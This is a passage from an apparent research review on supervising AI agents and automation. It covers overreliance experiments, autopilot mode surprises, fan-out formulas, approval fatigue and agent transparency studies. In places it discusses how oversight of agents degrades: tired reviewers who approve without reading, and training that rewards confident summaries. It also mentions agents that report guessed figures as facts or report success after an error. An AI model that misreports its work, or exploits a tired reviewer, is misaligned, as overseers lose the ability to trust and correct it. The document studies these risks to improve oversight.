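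They tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Each participant had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that suggested the right exit 80 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small mazes, the highlighted path made no notable difference to overreliance, because people could easily solve the maze themselves. It made none in medium mazes either, although the researchers had expected it to. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance. In a second study, some participants got the same path in words, as a long series of lefts, rights, ups and downs. They accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as those who got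 no explanation. The words contained the same information as the highlighting but took much more work to follow.

The researchers also made errors very easy to see by coloring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw this version. In another study, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

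Written directions are the closest case to an agent's full log, and the result for them suggests that a complete record may give the owner no protection at all if it is laborious to follow. The bonus result suggests that *L* should be the loss the supervisor feels, because an employee who won't have to deal with a missed error has less reason to look for it than the owner does.

The mazes are only partly comparable to agents' work. Anyone who followed the explanation of a maze could always see the error, but an agent may report a guessed figure in the same tone as a fact. A wrong accounting category may also be harder to recognize than a wall.

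Effort and reward probably do not explain everything either. In *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues started from findings that people often rely on automated aids too little or too much, and attributed both to a mix of cognitive, social and motivational processes. The maze studies were designed to limit some of these processes. Vasconcelos and colleagues called the system simply "the AI", gave no accuracy figures and withheld feedback during the main task, so that differences in trust would not obscure the effect of effort.

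### Why people leave an aid unused

The time and effort of specifying a task and handing it over can be enough to make people ignore a machine that works well. *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991) gives the example of multiplying 28 by 34. A computer does this far faster than a person, but not if the person must first write the program.

Kirlik's evidence came from a simulator in which people flew a scout helicopter over a partly forested area for 30 minutes at a time, looking for cargo and enemy craft. They also typed instructions to four other helicopters. They could engage the scout's autopilot by marking a destination on a map and pressing a button. It steered around trees, but it flew at no more than 75 percent of full speed and used more fuel than a good pilot.

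The experimenters expected anyone flying alone to turn on the autopilot before typing and resume manual control afterwards. None of the five who flew alone did so. Two used the autopilot almost all the time, and one hardly used it. The other two switched between modes, but were no more likely to use the autopilot while typing than at other times.

Kirlik thought timing might be the reason. Engaging the autopilot took five to ten seconds, and a typing session lasted only five to fifteen. Some instructions were also urgent, and delaying them made the pilot more likely to lose one of the other helicopters. If he let go of the controls instead, the scout coasted to a stop and stayed in the air.

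To see what a well-adapted pilot would do, Kirlik built a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the best action depends only on the current state. It had four states, one for each combination of manual or automatic control with typing needed or not needed. In each state the pilot could choose either kind of control. The scout earned one point per second on autopilot, more or less than that under manual control, depending on the pilot's skill, and nothing when nobody was flying it. Typing sessions lasted 10 seconds on average, with 40 seconds between them.

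Suppose a pilot flies 40 percent better than the autopilot and loses nothing by typing late. If the autopilot takes one second to engage, he does best to switch it on for each typing session, which earns about 1.3 points per second. If it takes more than seven seconds, he does best never to use it. He then earns 1.4 points per second for four-fifths of the time and nothing for the rest, an average of about 1.1. When Kirlik penalized delays heavily, switching was best only if the autopilot took a second or less to engage. Otherwise the pilot should choose one kind of control and keep to it, as three of the five had done.

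The match between the model and the pilots is suggestive, but there were only five pilots, and Kirlik could not measure the true penalty for a delay. The model shows which behavior would have been sensible, but not why any pilot chose it. Kirlik (1993), the journal version of this work, presented the method partly as a way to specify an aid's features before building it.

The same reasoning applies when the shop owner has one odd payment to look up. If explaining the task to the agent takes five minutes and finding the payment herself takes four, no improvement in the agent's accuracy will make it worth using. A designer who saw only that she rarely used the agent might conclude that she didn't trust it, and add explanations that made it even slower to use.

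### When an agent should act, ask or stay silent

An agent can reduce the time its supervisor spends on instructions by guessing what she wants, but wrong guesses and questions also take up her time. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats the choice between guessing and asking as a problem in decision theory. The paper describes LookOut, a Microsoft research prototype that read an email when the user opened it and estimated the probability that she would want to schedule an appointment. Depending on that probability, LookOut filled in an appointment for her to edit, asked whether she wanted one, or did nothing.

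Horvitz gave each possible outcome a utility, a number from zero to one for how good it is for the user. If *p* is now the probability that she wants the service, the expected utility of acting is

*p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted).

The expected utilities of asking and of doing nothing have the same form. The agent should choose whichever option has the highest.

In the aquarium task, the agent must decide whether to use the prices for Washington State residents. Suppose it estimates a 60 percent chance that the family lives there. The utilities below are invented. Wrongly assuming residency is the worst outcome, because the parent would count on a discount she can't get. Asking her leads to the right prices but interrupts her, so its utility is 0.8 whether or not the family lives in Washington.

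| Choice | If the family are residents | If they are not | Expected utility at 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act: use resident prices | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Ask her | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Stay silent: keep ordinary prices | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 |

With these utilities, the agent should stay silent below 25 percent, ask between 25 and 80 percent, and act above 80 percent, so at 60 percent it should ask. Maes's mail agent also had two thresholds, but its user chose them. Horvitz derived his thresholds from how bad each kind of mistake would be, though LookOut also let users set them by hand.

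The thresholds depend on the situation. If the parent is in a meeting and an interruption lowers the value of asking to 0.5, asking is never the best choice. The agent should then use resident prices when the probability is above about 56 percent and ordinary prices when it is below. Horvitz noted that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the agent should require a higher probability before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold falls.

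LookOut also adjusted how much it did and when. If it could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz preferred an agent that did less, but correctly, when it was uncertain. He timed how long people read a message before turning to the calendar, and used the results to delay LookOut's offers until the user was likely to be ready.

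This approach gives a principled way to decide when feedback is worth an interruption, but it depends on a reliable probability estimate. Horvitz trained LookOut to make one narrow decision, using about a thousand messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. A general agent makes many kinds of decision and has no comparable set of examples for most of them. The calculation also treats each question separately, although the twentieth in an hour may be worth less than the first because the user has stopped reading them. Experiments on approval requests have examined how much protection such questions give.

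### How many agents one person can supervise

If checking one agent takes little of the owner's time, she can give work to several at once. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculated it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to understand the robot's situation and give it new instructions. Then

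fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If each agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the supervisor can attend to four others while the first one works, so she can supervise five. If each needs ten minutes, she can supervise three. If agents produce longer logs that take longer to check, she can therefore supervise fewer of them, even if they work just as well.

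The formula assumes that the agents are alike, that their work is independent and that each needs attention just when the supervisor becomes free. Five agents with these times fill her 25-minute cycle, leaving no time for a difficult case or her own work. The formula also treats interaction time as fixed, although Olsen and Goodrich expected it to grow with the number of robots. They divided it into choosing a robot to attend to, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan as instructions. They thought the second step, recovering the context after each switch, probably limited fan-out most.

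Much of this effort is thinking, which researchers can't time by watching mouse clicks. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead measured fan-out and how long robots stayed active, then used the equation to calculate the interaction effort. By this method, a supervisor who can keep only three agents busy, each with a neglect time of 20 minutes, is spending about ten minutes on each, even if she types for only one minute.

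*Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared such predictions with performance. Twelve people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze during eight-minute sessions. Whenever a robot picked up an object, its operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for tasks such as identifying a target in a video. Teams of six robots collected more objects than teams of four, but teams of eight collected no more than teams of six. People with six or eight robots also left more of them in the maze when time ran out. Crandall and Cummings judged the practical limit to be between four and six robots.

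The simple formula did not predict this reliably. It gave a fan-out of little more than two with times measured in two-robot teams, and 4.3 with times from eight-robot teams. The estimate rose mainly because measured neglect time increased from 22 to 52 seconds as people had more robots to look after and intervened less often.

A later version of the formula counts the time a robot spends waiting for attention as part of the interaction time. If agents that need five minutes of attention also wait five minutes for it, the predicted fan-out drops from five to three. In the eight-robot teams, each robot spent about half its time waiting. Including the waits made the predictions more consistent across team sizes but much too low, at fewer than two robots. Both formulas are therefore better for showing what limits a supervisor than for choosing a number of agents.

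A supervisor may keep an agent waiting because she is busy with another agent or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. The second kind of wait can be the larger problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that including waits lowered the predicted number of simulated drones per operator by up to 67 percent, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. Waits of this second kind lowered the number by 36 percent even in a highly automated system that needed operators only for exceptions.

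When a maze robot reached its goal, it stopped and the screen showed that it needed attention. But a software agent that has misread an invoice may carry on and report success, so the supervisor can't tell when its neglect time ended. Careless checking also raises the fan-out that the formula gives. If she approves each agent's work after 30 seconds without reading it, the calculated fan-out rises from five to 41, but the only increase is in unchecked work.

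### Using an agent and policing it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that present agents require one person to pursue a goal and police the agent at the same time, which makes the sensible division of time described so far unrealistic. The shop owner wants her accounts finished, but she is also supposed to grant permissions, judge whether each step is correct and safe, and anticipate later problems. To do this well, she would have to follow the agent's reasoning, plans, tool use and output, all of which appear faster than she can read them.

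The paper predicts that people in this position will fall back on quick judgments. After many requests for permission, users approve without paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. They may also take a fluent explanation or a tidy plan as a sign that the work is sound. Wanting the job done adds to the pressure on the owner to approve, since asking questions delays it.

The paper's larger claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge, it argues that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to judge it, and it describes how agents might make this worse. If developers train agents on approvals as signs of good work, tired supervisors will reward confident summaries and easily skimmed plans. Later agents would then produce more of both, and supervisors would look even less closely.

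This position paper reports no new experiment. Its evidence about lost skills comes from research on other automation and on AI writing tools, and from developers' accounts of their own boredom and inattention. The training loop is a plausible risk, but nobody has yet shown how strong it is. The claim that the two roles conflict is better supported, because with current agents the same person requests the job and approves its steps.

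Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize while a long plan is under way. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but doubt that these are enough, since a tired person may not use them and an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. They also argue that better-aligned agents will still need oversight, because users want different and sometimes conflicting things, and an agent flexible enough to serve them all will still make mistakes.

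Some of their remedies reduce checking. Developers can set limits within which an agent needs no permission, let software check whatever requires no judgment, and group related actions for the supervisor to review together. Other remedies separate the two roles. A company can give the review to someone who gains nothing from approving the work, rotate reviewers before they tire, and plant known errors to test whether they are still paying attention. The shop owner, who works alone, can't hand the review to anyone else.

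Mitchell and colleagues also recommend deliberate friction, such as having the user record her own judgment before she sees the agent's. They acknowledge that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance this way. Friction also takes time on every job, including those the agent got right. Suppose it adds five minutes to the owner's two-minute look at the bare answer and raises her chance of catching an error from 10 to 30 percent. Under the cost model, if a missed error wastes two hours, catching more errors saves her 4.2 minutes per job, which is less than the five minutes added. If a missed error wastes ten hours, it saves her 23.4 minutes per job.

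## What cockpit studies and software outages show

Coordination between airline pilots and autopilots can fail even though the pilots have years of training, written procedures and a colleague in the next seat. For decades, researchers and accident investigators have recorded how this happens, and software engineers now publish similar accounts of outages.

### Flight modes and a climb that did not stop

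The autoflight system of a modern airliner includes an autopilot, an automatic throttle and a flight management system, which is a computer that stores the route and calculates how to fly it. The system can fly the aircraft in many ways, called modes. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, list what a pilot needs to know about each mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what targets it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or misses them. In heading select mode, for instance, the system turns the aircraft to a compass heading the pilot has dialed in. In vertical speed mode, it holds a chosen rate of climb or descent.

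Using the wrong autopilot mode can be fatal. In 2004 a Pinnacle Airlines jet crashed after its crew climbed in vertical speed mode to 41,000 feet, where the aircraft had dangerously little energy left. PARC/CAST (2013), a report to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses the case to show that pilots do not always know what a mode will do in particular circumstances.

Mode awareness is knowing what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. Researchers call it an automation surprise when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect.

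Pilots select modes with buttons and knobs on a control panel. They can tell which mode is active from lamps on the panel and from green or white text on the flight display, as shown in a diagram published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). But some modes change without any action by the pilot, for example when the aircraft can no longer hold the path it was following. According to a presentation to the RAeS Human Factors Group (2000), a British aviation body, the panel and the text are in different places, and pilots had no clear guidance on how to monitor them.

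One of Mauro and colleagues' scenarios shows how an automatic mode change can surprise a pilot. The altitudes here are invented. Air traffic control clears an aircraft to climb from 10,000 feet to 15,000. The pilot sets 15,000 on the panel and the aircraft climbs. Near that altitude, the system switches by itself to altitude capture, the mode that levels the aircraft off, and the letters ACQ, for "acquire", begin to flash on the display. Just then, at 14,200 feet, the controller asks for 14,000 instead. The pilot dials in 14,000, but the aircraft keeps climbing and does not level off at any altitude, because the system does not respond to new inputs in capture mode.

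Nothing has broken, and the pilot has entered the right number in the right place. The height at which capture begins varies with the aircraft's energy, so she could not have learned a fixed value, and she cannot set it herself. Her manual flying experience does not help either, because when flying by hand she can stop a climb whenever she likes.

### Why researchers speak of coordination

David Woods and Nadine Sarter did much of the research on these events. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reported on pilots' experience with the flight management system and on an experiment that tested how well they understood it. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Woods and Sarter, 1997) examined pilots' operational experience with the Airbus A-320, one of the most highly automated airliners of its time. Woods and Sarter regarded automation surprises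 as symptoms of a mismatch between the capabilities of people and machines, so they expected a new design to bring new kinds of surprise.

In 2000 they published a full-mission simulation study, in which pilots flew a whole trip in a realistic simulator of the same aircraft. Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred, so more advanced automation had not removed the problem. Neither pilot reports nor simulations can establish how often it arises in daily service, because pilots tend to remember and report the striking cases, and researchers decide which situations a crew will meet in a simulator.

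In their 1998 report, Woods and Sarter concluded that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the user does not fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. All three conditions can be present in the altitude case. The system enters capture mode by itself, the pilot may not know that it will then stop responding to her inputs, and a flashing label does not show where the aircraft will end up.

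They also found that crews seldom discover the misunderstanding from the displays. Crews usually notice it when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started to descend. By then there may be too little time to recover.

Designers who heard about such events often told Woods and Sarter that the equipment had "performed as designed" and that the pilots had behaved erratically. Other people blamed excessive automation. Woods and Sarter rejected both explanations because each treats the person and the machine as separate components, one of which must have failed. In the altitude case, the system follows its rules and the pilot acts sensibly on what she believes. The problem is the mismatch between her belief and the rules, which an investigator will miss by examining only the pilot or only the system.

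They described a class of accident that they called "going sour", in which a series of small misjudgments and miscommunications between crew and automation turns a minor, recoverable event into a serious one. As the trouble grows, the crew has more to monitor and discuss, so automation that is awkward to use needs the most attention when the crew is busiest.

Because a going-sour accident has many steps, reviewers can always find one where a small change would have stopped it. They may then recommend a revised checklist or a bulletin reminding crews how a mode works. Woods and Sarter thought such repairs worthwhile but too narrow, since the next accident will follow a different sequence of steps.

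Describing failures as "coordination breakdowns" is partly a choice about where to look, and no single accident could prove that description wrong. But it draws attention to how people compensate for awkward equipment, as Christoffersen and Woods described. For example, instructors told Woods and Sarter that they warned crews about certain features or had a policy against using them. Most breakdowns in service had no significant consequences because somebody caught them, so a low accident rate is weak evidence that the automation is easy to work with.

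### How well pilots can explain a surprise

If gaps in understanding contribute to surprises, the size of those gaps matters. Mauro and colleagues gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of events in which a properly working system did something unexpected, and asked them to list as many explanations as they could. Of the 178 pilots whose questionnaires were usable, all explained the takeoff event and half explained each of the others. An explanation counted as sound if it gave an accurate cause, even if it did not describe how that cause produced the behavior.

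| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots whose explanations were all sound | Pilots with no sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam that leads to the runway | It met the beam too steeply, too fast and too close in | 83.1% | 9.0% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude | Capture mode was not responding to new inputs | 49.4% | 41.6% |
| Flew straight on when told to turn just after takeoff | The system does not allow turns below a certain height | 48.3% | 32.0% |
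| Kept its heading after a change of runway | The change left a gap in the stored route | 29.2% | 58.4% |
| Missed height limits during the descent | The aircraft's position, height and speed put them out of reach | 21.3% | 60.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 19 to 86 percent, but these figures appear to be numbers of pilots from the results table, not percentages.

Pilots did best on the radio beam, where the automation must solve the same problem as a pilot flying by hand. They did worst on the two events that depended on data and calculations inside the flight management computer, which they could not see. This suggests that a supervisor most easily anticipates mistakes she might make herself. The parent asking about the Seattle Aquarium can imagine an agent misreading a price, since people do that too, but is less likely to think of an error caused by how the agent stores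 what it has read.

The captains in the sample had flown almost 10,900 hours on average and the first officers about 2,400, but neither flight hours nor the source of their automation training predicted how well they did. Pilots who considered the flight management system predictable gave better explanations, but they may have found it predictable because they understood it.

The table may understate the pilots' knowledge, because some of the events may not have applied to the aircraft they flew and the researchers counted blank answers as wrong. It may also overstate what the pilots could work out in flight, since they answered the questionnaire at a desk, with no aircraft to fly. Mauro and colleagues concluded that current training was insufficient and that pilots needed to learn how the automation works as well as how to operate it. They doubted that designers could make the system much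 simpler, because it has to cope with a complex environment mostly without help.

### The accident record

The PARC/CAST report came from a working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers. The group studied reports on 26 accidents and 20 major incidents worldwide, and 734 reports that people in American aviation had filed about events they experienced between 2001 and 2007. It also had summaries of 9,155 ordinary flights with trained observers aboard, and it interviewed 11 operators, six manufacturers and a training organization.

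Mode selection errors were a factor in seven of the 26 accidents (27 percent). In more than half, investigators found that the pilots were out of the control loop and not ready to take over. In about a quarter, the pilots were overconfident in the automation.

A Flight Safety Foundation task force also found that poor interaction between crews and automatic flight systems helped cause 20 percent of 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. According to AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013), 72 percent of 151 respondents to a European survey agreed that it is difficult to regain control when the automation reaches its limits before disconnecting, as happened to the China Airlines 747 in Norman's account. These figures come from different samples and definitions, so they cannot show whether the problem was growing or shrinking.

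The observed flights are more useful for learning what protects a crew. The working group analyzed more than 2,200 observers' narratives of flights on which the crew's use of automation had been poor to marginal or outstanding. The use of modes contributed to more than 40 percent of the low ratings in the phases after takeoff and before landing. Some of these crews had become confused even though they followed the standard procedures of reading out the modes and cross-checking them. Other crews avoided confusion by knowing more than the procedures required and discussing beforehand what the automation would do.

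Airlines had tried to raise mode awareness by having pilots call out every mode change. Some found this burdensome and distracting. Several told the working group that they had stressed modes so heavily that pilots risked neglecting the flight path, which the modes are meant to control. An agent's supervisor could make the same mistake by following each of its steps and losing track of whether the result was any good.

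Automation can also mislead a crew without any change of mode. One airline described a type of flight management system that gave wrong guidance when pilots entered a certain descent requirement in the usual way, even though the entry looked correct at a glance. In 2005 a Southwest Airlines jet overran a runway in Chicago after its pilots used a laptop to calculate the landing distance without fully knowing what the program assumed. American investigators later recommended that such devices display their critical assumptions automatically. An agent that assumed the aquarium visitors lived in Washington State would likewise need to display that assumption.

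The report's 27 percent is a share of the accidents the group selected because they involved managing the flight path, not of all airline accidents. Pilots also choose which events to report, and the group warned that its frequencies do not represent those of actual operations. Even thorough investigators usually cannot establish what a crew intended or how they decided.

The record also covers failures more than successes. Observers noted malfunctions as a threat on 20 percent of ordinary flights. Malfunctions featured in over half of the major incidents but only 15 percent of the accidents. The working group regarded those major incidents as cases where pilots had handled the malfunction successfully. It found very few sources of data about what people do right.

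The FAA's work is also not fully independent of the academic research. In 1996, as Learmount reported, an FAA team called for "system solutions, not just point solutions". Woods and Sarter were members of both that team and the later working group. The flight observations are the strongest support from outside their own studies, because the observers recorded what crews did on ordinary flights, whether or not anything went wrong.

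### When automated software fails

Engineers who run large online services also supervise automation, such as programs that spread traffic across servers, restart failed components and install new code. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) studied the role of automation in software incidents using the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 public incident reports. Nash found 459 reports by searching for words such as "automated" and "load balancer", and kept 189 after closer review. Nash then coded each report for automation's role, such as detecting the problem, contributing to it, hindering the repair or helping to solve it.

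People had to step in to resolve 75 percent of the incidents. Automation often had more than one role in the same incident. The VOID (2024) said when announcing its annual report that automation often contributes to incidents and cannot solve them alone.

The sample leaves out most of the automation's successes, because a company has no reason to publish a report when a program restarts a failed server and no customer notices. We therefore can't infer that automation needs human help three times out of four. The sample does show that once trouble is serious enough to write about, people usually have to end it, and the automation may already have made it worse.

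Engineers responding to an outage also have to coordinate with one another. Laura Maguire, who studies how engineers respond to outages, describes one such response in ACM Queue. At 9:22 one morning, a user of an online service asked whether others were getting errors, and within minutes 40 had replied that they were. By 9:23, five engineers were reading logs. The first notice to users went out at 9:25. In under seven minutes, the engineers had proposed eight explanations and ruled out five. Ten minutes into the outage, ten people were responding, and they had also contacted the support teams of three other services.

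Maguire studies the work that such a response requires besides finding the fault. To bring in one more expert, somebody has to notice that the team needs help, decide which skill is missing, find out who is available, reach that person and wait for a reply. Then somebody has to prepare a summary and arrange access to the tools. On a quiet day this takes little effort, but in a fast-moving outage it falls on people who are already overloaded.

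A common remedy is to appoint an incident commander, one person who directs everybody else. Maguire argues that this works for routine incidents but creates a bottleneck in unusual ones. The commander must understand the technical situation well enough to anticipate events, which leaves less time for directing people. This conflict resembles the one Mitchell and colleagues saw between using an agent and policing it.

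Newcomers who ask for a briefing interrupt the people who could give it. Some responders therefore move to a private channel where they can think, and everyone else can no longer follow their progress. In their reviews, companies often treat these side channels as a breach of procedure and try to block them. Maguire considers them a reasonable response when coordination takes too much effort, and recommends supporting them while keeping the work done there connected to the wider response.

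The team's main chat channel records the discussion, but someone who joins late must scroll through it to learn which explanations the team is still considering and what it has decided. An agent's full log has the same weakness. At NASA's mission control, by contrast, off-duty controllers could join during a crisis and catch up without much burden on those already working.

Maguire also observes that colleagues share the effort of coordinating, whereas automation leaves most of it to people. Engineers have to configure a monitoring tool, learn how it works, keep up as it changes and put up with alerts sent regardless of the circumstances. Maguire does not measure this effort, so the article offers no estimate of how much sooner an outage would end with better tools.

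### The trouble with "should have"

*Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a Kitchen Soap blog post about a trading firm that lost $460 million in one day, warns readers of accident and outage reports against imagining a different ending. It quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who argued that a reviewer who lists what people should have done is using facts those people did not have at the time, and that the list does not explain why they acted as they did.

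The warning applies equally to claims that a clearer label would have saved a flight. Investigators cannot give up such reasoning, because any safety recommendation depends on it, including the one about landing calculations. But these recommendations remain hypotheses until somebody tests them.

### Trained crews and casual users

The parent with the aquarium question has no training on her agent, no procedures to follow, and no second person to check her understanding of it. Experienced crews have all of these and still misread automation, so she will probably misread her agent at times, though we can't estimate how often from cockpit studies. Her position is easier than a crew's because she has time to check and little to lose.

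Supervising a language-model agent is harder than supervising cockpit automation because the person has no altimeter to show that something has gone wrong. The best crews also protected themselves by anticipating what the automation would do, which depends on modes that follow fixed rules, and a language-model agent has no such modes.

Outage responders are more like a programmer who supervises several coding agents than pilots are. They are experts, but they often have to improvise, and the tools they supervise keep changing. They can also call in a colleague, but then they have to explain everything that has happened so far.

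## Simulator experiments on agent transparency and delegation

Simulator experiments can test ideas that accident and outage reports can only suggest. Researchers can assign people at random to different versions of an agent, or have everyone try all of them, and attribute a consistent difference in performance to the version. The experimenter usually chooses when the agent gives wrong advice, and so knows exactly when a supervisor should have refused it.

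### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people command a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered another as second best. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. Following Chen and colleagues' model, the first level showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added its predictions and their uncertainty.

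As the agent revealed more, people performed better, trusted it more and found it more usable. Neither their self-reported nor their objectively measured workload rose, and they took no longer to respond. In earlier experiments, transparency had improved performance but made the work harder and slower.

Someone who always took the agent's recommendation would have been right in five missions out of eight. To do better, people had to catch some of the agent's three errors without becoming so suspicious that they rejected its good plans. The extra information evidently helped them do this.

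### Reasons for leaving the route

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested whether an agent could reveal too much. Sixty people, with an average age of 21, each supervised a simulated military convoy made up of their own vehicle, a drone and a ground robot. An agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard, and the participant accepted or rejected it. Over three missions of about half an hour each, RoboLeader made 18 suggestions, of which six were wrong. Participants could recognize the wrong ones from a commander's messages about whether a hazard on the map was real or had cleared.

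They also watched camera feeds for threats, answered the commander's questions and ignored messages meant for other units. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of 20. One group saw only RoboLeader's recommendation to change path. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report behind it, for example one hour.

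| Average per person, unless stated | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| People who accepted no wrong suggestions, out of 20 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Good suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Seconds per decision | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Trust in the agent, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
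| Time pressure felt, out of 100 | 55.5 | 61.8 | 45.8 |
| Frustration felt, out of 100 | 49.3 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

People accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions when they were given no reason, about a fifth when they were given a reason, and 44 percent when they were also given the age of the report. Wright and colleagues had predicted both the drop and the later rise, and both were statistically significant.

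The result is weaker across all 18 decisions. Accepting every suggestion would have produced 12 correct decisions, and each group did somewhat better than that. The advantage of the group with reasons over the group without them fell just short of significance, and its lead over the group that also saw the report's age could easily be due to chance. The evidence that more information can be worse therefore depends on the six decisions per person where the suggestion was wrong, though these are the ones for which the convoy needed a supervisor.

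The reason probably helped by showing people which of the commander's messages to check the suggestion against. If RoboLeader cites fog and the commander has just reported that the fog has lifted, the mistake is obvious. The age of a report was harder to use because participants could not easily tell whether a four-hour-old report of fog still justified a detour. Wright and colleagues thought this ambiguity led people to defer to the agent. In a separate analysis of eye movements, *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Complacent Behavior* (2017), they concluded that people in the most transparent condition were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information than complacent.

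The participants who saw the extra item do not seem to have been overwhelmed, since they reported feeling less hurried and less frustrated than those who saw only a reason. They also scored higher on questions about the convoy's surroundings, perhaps because they had shifted their attention there from the route decisions. They may have found the extra item confusing or stopped judging the suggestions closely, but the experiment cannot show which.

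The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the amount of information from the effect of its kind. The age of a report added about three words to the message, and three clearer words might have done no harm. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that one badly chosen item can undo much of the benefit of a useful one, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a trace many pages long.

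The group that used RoboLeader best trusted it least, whereas trust and performance rose together in Mercado and colleagues' experiment. Designers therefore cannot infer from a high trust rating that people rely on an agent wisely.

In a follow-up experiment, 60 other people had more information of their own. The map now showed hazards on the alternative route as well as the planned one, and RoboLeader's reasons listed every hazard and the weight given to each. Giving reasons now made little difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. Adding the age of the reports again seemed to lower performance, and people decided faster. Individual differences, such as spatial ability, mattered more than before. One interpretation is that an agent's reasons are most valuable to supervisors who cannot see the situation for themselves, as is usual for people who have delegated a task.

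### What the reviews find

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for every experiment since 2000 that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. They started with 1,714 search results and ended with 17 experiments, about half of them military. Because the experiments differed so much in method and reporting, they compared the direction of the results and did not calculate an average effect.

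The overall trend favored transparency. Nine experiments measured situation awareness in Endsley's sense, and people's scores either improved or stayed the same. Only two experiments found that workload increased. Performance results depended on what people had to do:

- In six experiments, people responded to an agent's proposals. Three of these found that people became better at telling good proposals from bad ones, and none found that they became worse. Effects on speed went both ways.
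- In five, people supervised an agent and could step in. Awareness and performance tended to improve, with some exceptions.
- In six, people only watched. The results were unclear, partly because researchers seldom measured performance when participants had nothing to do.

None of the 17 tasks is the RoboLeader convoy, whose results would have complicated the finding about proposals.

In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi considered such narrative reviews inadequate and statistically combined the effects from ten studies. Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from them that transparency improves task performance on average. Individual positive results can still hold, because the experiments showed different information to different people for different purposes, and few designers need to know the average across all of these cases. But designers cannot safely assume that making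 an agent more transparent will make it better.

The evidence is more consistent on whether transparency helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice. In an experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), people with a more transparent aid used it more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload. Displaying the automation's confidence level had no net effect.

Showing uncertainty has produced mixed results in other studies too. In *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), adding it to an interface that already showed other information did not further raise operators' trust. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated a different interface for managing unmanned vehicles. People performed better when the interface showed uncertainty but seemed to find it less usable, so designers who relied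 only on user ratings might have removed the uncertainty information.

*When more is less* gives some support to the idea that an intermediate amount of transparency is best. In its driving simulator experiment, 48 people used a car that drives itself but sometimes hands control back, with an in-vehicle agent that gave them low, medium or high transparency. Those with the medium level reported more trust and less workload and had better situation awareness, but only when the agent was reliable. This suggests that designers cannot choose one level of transparency for all tasks if the agent's reliability varies between them.

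### Why workload seldom rises

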